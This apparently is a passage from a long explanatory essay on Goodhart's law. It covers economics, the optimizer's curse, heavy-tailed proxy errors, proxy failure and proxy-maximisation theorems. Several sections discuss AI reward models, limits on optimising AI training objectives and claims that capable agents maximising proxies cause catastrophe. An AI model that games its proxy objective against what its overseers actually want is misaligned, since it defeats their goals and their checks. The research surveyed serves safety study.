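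In a simplified economy, output above normal, in percentage points, equals 2 × (inflation − expected inflation). Inflation has averaged 2 percent, which is also what people expect. In years when inflation was 1, 2 or 3 percent, output was therefore −2, 0 or +2 points from normal. An economist who has no data on expectations will fit the line "output = 2 × inflation − 4". This line matches the past perfectly and implies that a permanent rise in inflation to 5 percent would keep output 6 points above normal.

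Suppose the central bank tries this, and people close half the gap between expected and actual inflation each year.

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Output above normal | Output predicted by the old line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.25 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.625 | 0.75 | 6 |
| Eventually | 5 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

The gain lasts only while people underestimate inflation. If the bank announced the new policy and everyone believed it, they would expect 5 percent from the start and output would not rise. Reversing the policy would also reduce output. Once people expect 5 percent, returning to 2 percent puts output 6 points below normal in the first year.

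Lucas didn't deny that the models forecast well over short periods. He noticed that forecasters often adjusted the constant in an equation after a run of errors. A forecaster in this economy who overpredicts output by 3 points in year 2 can lower the line by 3 points and be off by only 1.5 points in year 3. Lowering it by another 1.5 points leaves an error of 0.75 points in year 4. Yet the adjusted line still implies that each extra point of inflation permanently adds 2 points of output. Accurate short-term forecasts therefore don't show that a model is suitable for comparing policies.

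The equation that includes expected inflation holds in every row of the table. The simpler relation between inflation and output broke down because it left out expectations. Lucas's argument therefore allows economists to look for relations that remain stable when policy changes, whereas Goodhart's sentence gives no way to tell which regularities will survive.

Lucas's argument also applies when nobody is trying to exploit a statistical relation. One of his examples is consumer spending. Suppose people spend 90 percent of their permanent income, roughly the income they can count on in the long run, and do not change their spending in response to temporary ups and downs. If the variance of permanent income is twice that of temporary income, statisticians will find that an extra dollar of income goes with 0.9 × 2/(2 + 1) = 0.60 dollars of extra spending. If the government then introduces an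 insurance scheme that removes the temporary swings, every extra dollar is permanent and goes with 90 cents of extra spending. The relation has changed even though nobody used it for control or corrupted the figures, and people still spend the same share of their permanent income.

Lucas said that little in his essay was new. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) traces its advice on building models to earlier econometricians, particularly Ragnar Frisch. The paper also separates that advice from the historical claim that changing expectations explain why American inflation and unemployment were both high in the 1970s. Economists who worked with the models Lucas criticized, including Lawrence Klein and Alan Blinder, disputed this explanation. Klein also wanted to study how people form expectations, rather than assume that they forecast as well as the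 available information allows.

Both sides could be partly right. If people are slow to notice a new policy, or it barely affects their plans, the old estimates may still be good enough for a decision. In 2015 the French Treasury was still using a model of the kind Lucas criticised, as Goutsmedt and colleagues report. On inflation, however, Lucas's side largely prevailed. *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s* (Goodhart, 1992) described general acceptance that higher inflation does not bring lasting growth in output.

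Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's argument but is rather more general. People who are subject to a target change their behaviour, and the authority that set it may do so too. The authority wants to report success, so it may overlook manipulation that improves the figures. Here Goodhart is closer to Campbell, whose police officers also want better figures. Lucas's households and firms are only trying to avoid mistakes about their own future, and don't care about the official figures.

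### From a regularity to a measure

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appeared in her 1997 article about the auditing of British universities, which drew on Hoskin (1996). McIntyre (2000) credits her with restating the law "more succinctly and more generally". Hoskin, in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, had given the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and treated it as an unavoidable result of holding people accountable through numbers. Goodhart had repeated his own version in a book in 1984.

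The new wording also changed the claim. Goodhart's law was about a relation between two quantities, such as money and income. A central bank could count deposits correctly and still find that the total had become a poor guide to inflation, because the relation between money and income had broken down. Hoskin and Strathern wrote about whether a single measure is good, which depends on its purpose. They also dropped "tend to", which turned a tendency into a rule without exceptions.

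Strathern was thinking of examinations. She added that the more people expect students to get a 2:1, the second-highest class of British degree, the less a 2:1 distinguishes one student from another. If half of a university's graduates get at least a 2:1, an employer knows that an applicant with one is in the upper half. If 95 percent do, the employer learns only that the applicant is not in the bottom 5 percent. This would happen even if the students had worked harder and knew more. A target can therefore help students learn while making the measure worse at ranking them.

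The law's meaning has changed further since then. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, defines it as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, and McIntyre compares it to the uncertainty principle in physics. But Goodhart was concerned with what happens when people use a regularity for control, and Campbell had evidence that counting alone can be harmless. He noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, although officials took far fewer precautions against census fraud. He thought this trust was justified because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census.

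### Who said it first?

Jeff Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell came before Goodhart, since versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, agrees that Campbell was first and says the two men noticed the problem independently.

Whether *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) counts as an early version of Campbell's law depends on how complete such a version must be. Campbell warned in it that administrators would sabotage measurements that threatened them, and that publishing an indicator could affect its later values, but he did not combine these points into a law linking the use of an indicator to its corruption. He presented a version of the 1976 paper in Hungary in May 1974, 14 months before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. If that version included the two laws, Campbell was also first with the full statement.

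Others had described parts of the problem earlier. In *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz discussed how skilled people can pursue their own ends at the expense of an assigned task, especially when its goals are too subtle to specify fully. Campbell cited a 1956 essay by V. F. Ridgway on the harm performance measures do in organisations.

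Rodamar's case is stronger for the wording that people now quote than for Goodhart's own. In 1976 Campbell wrote that when test scores become the goal of teaching, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort education. Strathern wrote something close to this about examinations 21 years later, under Goodhart's name. Goodhart's own wording is further from Campbell's, because Campbell did not write about money and income or propose a law about statistical regularities in general.

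## How does choosing by a proxy separate it from the goal?

A proxy can follow a goal closely across all the available options and still mislead someone who picks the one with the highest score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In its basic set-up, a decision-maker cares about a goal *G* but sees only a proxy *M*, and accepts the options whose *M* is above some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the selection pressure.

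| Variant | What separates the proxy from the goal | Does it need an opponent? | Does it need a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly luck | No | No |
| Extremal | The highest scores lie where the proxy and the goal are related differently | No | Yes, about that relation |
| Causal | The decision-maker's own action changes the relation | No | No, though foresight can limit the harm |
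| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the choice | Yes | Not necessarily |

Choosing by a proxy can separate it from the goal even when nobody confuses the two, so ridding every manager of that confusion (surrogation) would not prevent the separation. The two problems often occur together, but they have different remedies.

### The luckiest of 1,000 plots

Suppose a plant breeder has 1,000 new lines of wheat and wants the one with the highest yield. She grows each line on one small plot, and the harvest depends partly on the line and partly on luck, such as good soil. Let *G* be how far a line's true yield is above average, *E* the effect of luck on its harvest, and *M* = *G* + *E* how far its measured yield is above average. Assume *G* and *E* are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

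The variances of independent variables add, so *M* has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best plot scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58. Since *G* and *E* have the same distribution and count equally in the sum, each contributes half of that on average. The breeder can therefore expect the line she picks to have a true yield of 2.29, compared with 3.24 if she could see *G* directly.

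| Lines tested | Measured yield of the chosen line | Its true yield | True yield of the best line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Choosing by the proxy still helps a great deal. A line with a true yield of 2.29 is better than about 99 percent of the others, and the breeder does better still if she tests more lines. But half of the apparent gain is luck, however many she tests. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a preprint that compares Goodhart's law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, shows that if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of *ρ*, a share *ρ*² of the apparent gain is real. Here *ρ* is 0.71, so *ρ*² is one half. Although the preprint draws on physics, it notes a difference, which is that selecting harder increases both the real gain and the waste.

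Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant regressional and say that no one using an inexact measure can avoid it. The breeder can reduce it, though, by growing each line on two plots and averaging the results. This halves the variance of the luck and raises the expected true yield of her chosen line from 2.29 to 2.65. With single plots, she would have to test about 6,500 lines to do as well.

### The optimizer's curse

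A breeder who trusts the measured 4.58 will be disappointed when farmers grow the wheat. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, showed that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. In their simplest example, three alternatives are each worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects to gain 0.85 on average but gains nothing. With 30 such alternatives, the disappointment would average about 2.

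The disappointment shrinks when one alternative really is better, but slowly. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives figures for three alternatives whose true values are evenly spaced. When neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best alternative 73 percent of the time and still overestimates its value by 0.54 on average. At two standard deviations, the figures are 92 percent and 0.21. The original paper gave the two overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation.

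*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't make the decision a bad one. The breeder's highest-scoring line is still her best choice, but the 4.58 will mislead her if she uses it to decide whether the line will repay the cost of bringing it to market. Contractors face a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the firm that bids lowest for a job has probably underestimated the cost.

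Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the decision-maker states how the true values are likely to be spread (the prior) and how accurate the estimates are, then uses Bayes's rule to calculate each alternative's expected true value and ranks the alternatives by it. In the breeder's case, this means multiplying each score by var(*G*)/(var(*G*) + var(*E*)), which is one half. Her best line then has an estimate of 2.29, which is right on average, so she needs no further allowance for having picked the top score.

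Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but if some scores are less accurate than others, correcting for luck can change it. Suppose one line scores 5 on a plot where luck has a standard deviation of 2, and another scores 4 on a plot where it has a standard deviation of 1. The expected true yields are 5 × 1/(1 + 4) = 1 and 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2, so she should choose the line with the lower score.

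The correction depends on the accuracy of the prior. If the breeder believes that true yields have a standard deviation of 2, she will multiply her scores by 4/5, expect 3.67 from her best line, and still get 2.29. With 1,000 scores she can catch the mistake, because their variance would be about 5 if she were right and is actually about 2. Statisticians build this check into hierarchical models, which estimate the prior from the data. Someone comparing only three options can learn little about the prior this way.

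Companies that run many experiments at once have enough data to apply shrinkage routinely. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that its version, tested at Meta, had less bias than existing methods even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

### Leaving the range of the data

In the wheat example, the relation between score and goal is the same at every level. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases "extremal" when selection leads into a region where the relation is different.

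Suppose an investor ranks farmland by the nitrogen in its soil. Unknown to her, a field with *n* kilograms of nitrogen per hectare yields 4 + 0.04*n* − 0.0001*n*² tonnes. All the fields in her records have between 0 and 50 kilograms, and in that range the line 4 + 0.035*n* is always within 0.07 tonnes of the true yield. She then buys the field with the most nitrogen on the market, which has 400 kilograms. Her line predicts 18 tonnes, but the field yields 4, the same as a field with no nitrogen. A field with 200 kilograms would have yielded 8 tonnes, the highest possible.

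The investor's rule was too simple, but her data hardly showed it. In other cases, the process itself changes at some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Anyone who has learned from ordinary days how much damage to expect at each reading will underestimate the damage from a severe storm.

Unlike the breeder, the investor has made a mistake, and she can't fix it by discounting high scores by a fixed proportion. More records of fields with little nitrogen would help only slowly, because the curve barely bends there. Records of a few fields with 200 or 300 kilograms would reveal the problem at once. If she can't get such records, she can limit her choice to fields like those in her existing records. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a preprint on risks from AI, recommends more generally that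 people validate a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide.

### When the decision-maker's action breaks the link

The breeder and the investor only choose among things that already exist. A decision-maker who instead acts on the world to raise the proxy can break the proxy's link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the causal variant.

An infection raises a patient's temperature, which raises the reading on a thermometer. As long as nobody interferes, a normal reading is a good sign. But a doctor could also get a normal reading by dipping the thermometer in cold water, which changes only the measure, or by putting the patient in an ice bath, which changes the step between the infection and the measure. Neither cures the infection. Doctors made a less obvious mistake of this kind when they gave heart patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which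 are a warning sign. In a large trial, patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than those who didn't.

The proxy and the goal can also share a cause. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skill, which affects their scores on two different tests. Suppose each score is the sum of this skill and an ability specific to that test, and that the skill and the two abilities are independent and have equal variance. The two scores then have a correlation of 0.5. If the teacher brings every pupil up to the same high level of skill, both scores rise, but the correlation falls to zero, so one score no longer helps predict the other.

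Manheim and Garrabrant say that the causal variant requires no uncertainty or misunderstanding. A developer may know exactly how much power a turbine produces at each wind speed and still get less than that relation suggests, because many turbines in one valley slow the wind. Yet they later attribute causal effects to missing understanding or a lack of foresight. The two statements can both be true, because the turbines slow the wind whatever the developer knows, but a developer who foresees this can work out how many to build.

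The usual solution is an experiment in which a researcher changes the proxy in randomly chosen cases and checks whether the goal changes too. Records of untreated patients cannot show what an ice bath does, however many there are.

### Someone with other aims

Unlike a breeder's wheat, people respond to the choice of measure. In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims exploits how the decision-maker will choose.

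Suppose a ministry will build the 25 roads with the highest traffic forecasts, and a contractor who owns a quarry draws up the list of candidates. He knows of 100 possible roads that would all carry about the same traffic. Half are near his quarry and half are far away, and in each half the forecasts are too high for 25 roads and too low for the other 25. He proposes the near roads with high forecasts and the far roads with low ones. The list looks balanced and he has not altered any forecasts, but the ministry will choose all 25 roads near his quarry. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version of this model, the agent (here, the contractor) selects for the product of its own goal and the error in the regulator's proxy (here, the forecasts the ministry uses).

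The term "cobra effect" describes cases where a regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. British officials in India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The story may be a legend, but American police officers did something similar when they traded lighter sentences for confessions to raise their clearance rates.

Some cases can be classed as either causal or adversarial. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) derives an exact formula for how an agent's behaviour shifts once it knows its evaluator's policy, and classes this as causal. Since the agent is pursuing its own interests, one could also call it adversarial. The distinction is still useful when choosing a remedy. A better forecast would reduce the contractor's opportunities, but he could look for errors in it too. The ministry would do better to draw up the list itself, or give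 the job to someone who gains nothing from the result.

### When one huge error beats every good option

The breeder's selection worked because large errors were very rare. Suppose instead that a clerk records the yield of one average line as 80 tonnes per hectare instead of 8.0. If the breeder keeps the 100 lines with the highest recorded yields, the error hardly matters, and their true yields average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If she keeps only ten, the average is about 1.7, compared with 1.9 without the error. If she keeps only the top line, she gets the misrecorded one, whose true yield is average.

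A breeder would know that 80 tonnes of wheat per hectare is impossible, but people often choose by measures without knowing which values are possible. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as *x* grows. Errors from a misplaced decimal point have the same effect here, although they aren't strictly heavy-tailed because their size is limited.

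Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the goal and the error are independent, that the goal has a finite average, and that the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, with a tail heavier than the goal's by a sufficient margin. As the threshold for the proxy rises without limit, the average goal value of the options above it returns to the average of all the options, so very strict selection does no better than picking at random.

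When a score is the sum of the goal and an error, a high score usually comes from the most likely combination of the two. Suppose an option scores 10. If the goal and the error are both normal, with density proportional to exp(−*x*²/2), a split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as an error of 10 and a goal of 0, so a high score is good evidence of a high goal. If the goal is still normal but the density of large errors falls only as *x*^(−3.5), an error of 10 and a goal of 0 is more than 20,000 times as likely as a split of 5 and 5, so a high score is evidence of a large error and tells us almost nothing about the goal.

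Kwa and colleagues also prove an opposite result, in which the average value of the goal grows without limit as the threshold rises. This holds if the goal has no upper limit, the error is independent of the goal, and the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does. They found signs of light tails in the AI reward models they tested.

One proposed remedy is a score with an upper bound or a light tail. The breeder, for example, could discard any yield above 12 tonnes. But a cap can hide real differences as well as errors. Profits from trading shares are themselves heavy-tailed, so a capped reward would give a trading program no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

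### What a falling correlation means

When a proxy correlates only weakly with the goal among the top scorers, it is a poor guide to which of them is best, but selecting more strictly on it can still improve the group's average. In the wheat example, the correlation is 0.71 across all lines, 0.38 in the top tenth, 0.25 in the top thousandth and 0.19 in the top millionth. The average true yield in those three top groups still rises from 1.2 to 2.4 to 3.5.

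In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out what happens to both quantities under several combinations of goal and error. All the results in this table assume that the goal and the error are independent.

| Goal | Error | Correlation among the top scorers | Average goal among the top scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Falls towards 0 very slowly | Keeps rising |
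| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Reaches 0 | Levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Turns negative, then returns towards 0 | Rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Rises towards 1 | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | Turns negative | Eventually falls back |

The negative correlations arise because, under a power law, options that need a larger error to pass the threshold overshoot it by more on average. If the density of the error falls as *x*^(−3.5), errors above *x* average 1.67*x*. With a threshold of 10, an option with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 10, so if it passes, it scores 16.7 on average. An option with a goal of 1 needs an error of only 9, so it averages 1 + 15 = 16. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher. With exponential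 errors, the average overshoot is the same for every option, so the correlation is zero.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that in heavy-tailed cases, even if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. As a general rule, this is far too strict. The breeder's correlation was only 0.71, and she was right to pick the top line out of 1,000. Even in one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own examples, where the goal and the error both follow power laws, the rule would allow selecting no narrower than about one option in 256, but the harm starts only at about one in four million.

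### When the error depends on the goal

If the proxy's error is independent of the goal, heavy tails in the error can eliminate the benefit of selection, but selection still does no worse on average than picking at random. If the error depends on the goal, selection can do worse than random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but a heavier tail when that value is lower. The highest scores then come mostly from terrible options, and as the selection threshold rises, the average value of the goal falls without limit.

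Selection can also fail without heavy tails if the error depends on the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Options with goal values between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others have no error. The proxy is unbiased at every level of the goal. But a very high score almost always belongs to a mediocre option with a large positive error, because options with goal values that high are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues say that the average goal value of the selected options tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It should tend to 1, because the best of the mediocre options need the smallest error to pass the threshold, but in both cases the average stops growing.

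Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the dependence between goal and error more systematically. When both are normal and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal value among those selected keeps rising with the threshold, however the two are correlated. They call this case "benign" because the goal still improves even though the correlation between proxy and goal vanishes among the top scorers. Their assumption about the variances matters because it guarantees that the proxy and goal are positively correlated to begin with.

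Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which large errors fall mainly on options with a low goal value, so the average goal value sinks towards its minimum. Surprisingly, it sinks faster when the error has a lighter tail. Doubling an already high threshold cuts the average to a quarter in one version of the example and to a sixteenth in a version with a lighter tail. How the error is related to the goal can therefore matter as much as how heavy the error's tail is.

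### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply these results to general-purpose AI. Developers cannot write down exactly what they want, so they cannot know how the gap between their goal and the training objective is distributed. Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict when further optimisation will start to do harm, so developers need to limit it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a theorem that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising almost any proxy that people could practically specify, although a less capable agent can improve on the status quo.

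Maier and colleagues go further and call the harmful case a plausible default. Not knowing which case applies doesn't by itself justify this, because it doesn't rule out the benign case either. They also argue that the gap can grow in any of the many respects the objective leaves out. This is plausible, but the theorems they cite don't establish it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves say their results for independent errors don't apply to algorithms in use, where the goal and the error are probably related. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is more cautious and says that the four mechanisms don't imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse.

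People can often catch a proxy's bad choices if they can check the goal itself. The breeder can sow her 20 highest-scoring lines again on larger plots the following year, even if she didn't know the distribution of her errors in advance. A line that scored well because of good soil or a misplaced decimal point will probably drop out. The ministry can count the cars on a few of its new roads before it pays for more. A developer who can judge an AI system's behaviour only by the same kind of score used to train it has no comparable second test.

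## Does pursuing a proxy always end in harm, and what can prevent it?

Pursuing a proxy doesn't always end in harm. "Harm" can mean that people end up worse off than they could have been, or worse off than when they started. The wheat breeder who chose her highest-scoring line probably missed the best one, but the line she got was still far better than average. When officials in colonial Hanoi paid people to kill rats, the number of rats surged.

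### Rat tails in Hanoi

In the spring of 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared bubonic plague and offered a reward for every dead rat. The corpses became a nuisance, so the officials began paying anyone in the city one cent per tail instead. People soon saw live rats without tails. Some residents had apparently cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed, while others farmed them. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their rats, which were now worthless.

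In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) use this story to introduce a general claim. In their terms, a regulator steers agents towards a goal. They argue that when a regulator uses an imperfect proxy, pressure pushes the proxy away from the goal if two conditions hold. The agents' rewards or survival must depend on the proxy, and there must be ways to raise the proxy that don't serve the goal equally well. Hanoi met both conditions, since anyone who wanted the money could kill wild rats, cut off tails or start a farm.

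Pursuing a proxy can cause harm even when nobody cheats. John and colleagues describe dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other, as one of the brain's proxies for the value of an action. Addictive drugs act directly on the dopamine system, so the brain comes to overvalue taking them, and the addict neglects food, friends and health.

John and colleagues use "proxy failure" to mean only that a proxy diverges from its goal, and they accept that something may hold back the pressure toward divergence. A proxy may be hard to raise without advancing the goal, just as people can hardly lift heavier weights without getting stronger. It may also rise for everyone and still rank them correctly, as when every student's grade goes up by the same amount. A regulator with rivals may have to fix a bad proxy to survive. A University of Bonn interview about the article (2023) gives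 competitive markets as an example.

Competition can also make things worse. Oliver Braganza, who co-wrote the article, had argued earlier in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors. Teachers who compete for bonuses have more reason to raise scores by any available means. Schools that compete for pupils have a reason to prevent this, but only if parents can see more than the scores. Competition from other banks did not stop Wells Fargo's staff from opening accounts in secret.

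Because the claim is about a pressure, a measure that stays accurate doesn't refute it; a defender can always answer that something must have held the pressure back. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to predict which measures will go wrong from the number of available shortcuts and the strength of the constraints. John and colleagues expect failure to be more likely in more complex systems, but they call this a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

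In one of the journal's commentaries on the article, Browning and Veit (2024), who work on animal welfare, find the case for a single underlying phenomenon convincing. In another, *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, Pernu (2024) replies that the account isn't fully general, and that whether a proxy fails depends on how wide a view the observer takes. For example, if a peahen's goal is healthy chicks, choosing a mate by a tail that slows him down looks like a failure. If her goal is many descendants, it may be a success, because sons with showy tails will attract mates of their own. The officials in Hanoi had stated their goal, but biologists have to infer the peahen's from her behaviour, so they can't check directly which description is right.

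Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024), writing about measurement in psychology, describe a trade-off between how easy a proxy is to read and how faithful it is. For example, the switch from corpses to tails made handling easier, but a tail doesn't prove that the rat is dead.

Watve (2024) argues in *Proxy failure in academia* that the problem has gone further in universities than the article describes. Different players can worsen each other's proxy failures, and outsiders can exploit the numbers that researchers need. For example, a journal that charges authors a fee and a researcher who needs publications can both gain from a paper that isn't worth reading. Reforming only one of them would leave the other's incentives in place.

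### What happens to the features a proxy omits

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved the more exact result that Neth builds on, that maximising a proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible level. They had AI systems in mind, but their model also fits schools and test scores. It rests on these assumptions:

- A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters, and each feature has a lowest possible level.
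- True value depends on all the features and the proxy on only some of them. Both rise whenever a feature they depend on rises.
- Every feature uses up some of a limited budget, whether or not the proxy counts it.
- Small changes in the features produce only small changes in value, proxy and cost.
- The process settles on an affordable state where the proxy is as high as possible. Nothing is uncertain, and nobody else interferes.

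The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum while some omitted feature is still above its lowest level. Lowering that feature slightly frees some of the budget without affecting the proxy. Spending the freed budget on a feature that the proxy counts raises the proxy, so it can't have been at its maximum. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Any hour spent making a paper more original could go into another paper, so the department ends up flooding journals with variations of the same paper.

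The assumption about the budget is the easiest to doubt. The theorem applies only when the omitted features compete with the counted ones for it. If the University of Sussex study is right, reading whole novels may not compete with raising test scores.

The theorem also doesn't show that neglecting a feature does harm. Suppose a budget of five units can go to *x* or *y*, and true value is *x* + 2*y*. True value is highest when all five units go to *y*, so someone who maximises *y* alone makes the best choice.

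Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore added a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of value, the states that are within the budget and at least that good form a bounded region that includes its own edge, ignoring the features' lowest levels. A feature then can't keep changing in one direction without eventually breaking the budget or pushing value below that level. When Compactness holds, maximising any such proxy will eventually push value as low as you like, as long as some omitted feature can fall far enough.

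### Happiness and beauty

Neth tests the condition on a world with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can fall below zero. True value is *x* + *y*, and the budget allows any state where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state splits the budget equally, with *x* and *y* both about 3.32 and a true value of about 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so people maximise happiness alone.

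Suppose they start with 3 of each. Neth makes no assumption about the route they take, but on one possible route they use up the spare budget before they sacrifice any beauty.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step, but value rises at first and then falls. By the end, people give up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness and are worse off than when they started.

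If they start with 2 of each, maximising happiness takes them to the same final state, but value rises from 4 to 4.25. They could have done much better, but they are still better off than before. Compactness holds in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether people will end up worse off than they were. Neth argues that it is too weak in this respect. The people who start with 2 of each are protected because beauty can't fall below zero. If it could fall to −10, value would end at about −5.7.

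Neth also finds Compactness too strong, because it rules out any limit on how bad things can get. Suppose we convert value to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula 1/(1 + *e*^−(*x*+*y*)), which keeps the states in the same order. People who start with 3 of each still end up worse off, as value falls from 0.998 to 0.986. But Compactness now fails, because every state has a value of at least 0, however far its features fall.

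Neth proposes two conditions instead, one for each kind of harm. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest value has at least one omitted feature above its lowest level. In that case, maximising the proxy can't lead to the best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its lowest level now, and every feasible state where that feature is at its lowest level is worse than the present one. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are today. In the happiness and beauty example, Minimal Balance holds wherever people start, while Actual Balance holds if they start with 3 of each but not if they start with 2.

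These conditions are weaker than Compactness. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from worse to better, and Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best. But Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion. It says that any state with the omitted features at their lowest levels is worse than the present one, so once we know those features will fall that far, there is little left to prove. The condition is most useful as a question to ask about a particular case. Neth finds it plausible that the world is at least somewhat well-rounded, and that there is usually some reason for the way things are. That view is more convincing for a good school than for one where hardly any child can read.

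All of these results describe the eventual outcome, but not how soon it arrives. If people in the table raise happiness by 0.1 a year, value falls below its starting level after 10 years. If they raise it by 0.01 a year, that takes a century. Neth still thinks the results are a problem for cost-benefit analysis and for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, because both rely on proxies. The problem is greatest for someone who keeps maximising one fixed proxy. An agency that uses cost-benefit analysis only to reject dams that cost more than they return does much less to maximise its proxy.

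### Changing the proxy, or stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as conditions change. At each point, someone works out how much true value an extra unit of the budget would add if it went to each feature. The proxy then covers only the features where it would add the most and the least, while the others stay fixed. For example, with 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, a little more of the budget adds four times as much value if it goes to beauty rather than happiness, so a proxy that covers both would shift resources toward beauty. They show that this method leads to the best state if Compactness holds.

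Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure every feature or its effect on value, so someone who could measure both would hardly need a proxy.

A more modest remedy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", needs people to know only whether things are getting better or worse. They pursue the best proxy they have, stop when true value starts to fall, and look for a better proxy. People who start with 2 of each feature could raise happiness to 4 without giving up any beauty, taking value from 4 to 6. If they stopped there, they would miss the best possible value of 6.64 but avoid the fall to 4.25.

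The damage from pursuing a proxy often shows up late. A school that drops novels this year may not find out for a decade whether its pupils have become adults who read. Things may also get worse for reasons unrelated to the proxy, and then abandoning it would end something useful. Even when everyone can see the damage, Neth notes, people may keep pursuing the proxy for legal or institutional reasons.

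### Measures that are harder to game

Other remedies change the measure so that people gain less by distorting it. Manheim compares several and finds that each has a cost.

| Method | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Using several measures | People have less reason to neglect what any one measure omits | Measuring takes more time, and one trick may work on all of them |
| Keeping the measure secret | People can't aim at a measure they don't know | They may work it out from who gets rewarded, and it can seem unfair |
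| Choosing the weights afterwards | Gaming one measure may earn nothing | Feedback comes late, and whoever chooses can play favourites |
| Randomising | Gaming pays less on average | Luck affects the rewards, and people may lose motivation |
| Adding human judgement | Colleagues notice careless work that the numbers miss | It takes time and encourages flattery |

If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, science, art and physical education don't affect it. Manheim argues that even a crude measure, such as the time spent on art, would reduce the pressure to drop those lessons. But extra tests take time from teaching, and they don't help if pupils can cheat on all of them. Neth adds that a set of proxies can still omit what nobody can measure.

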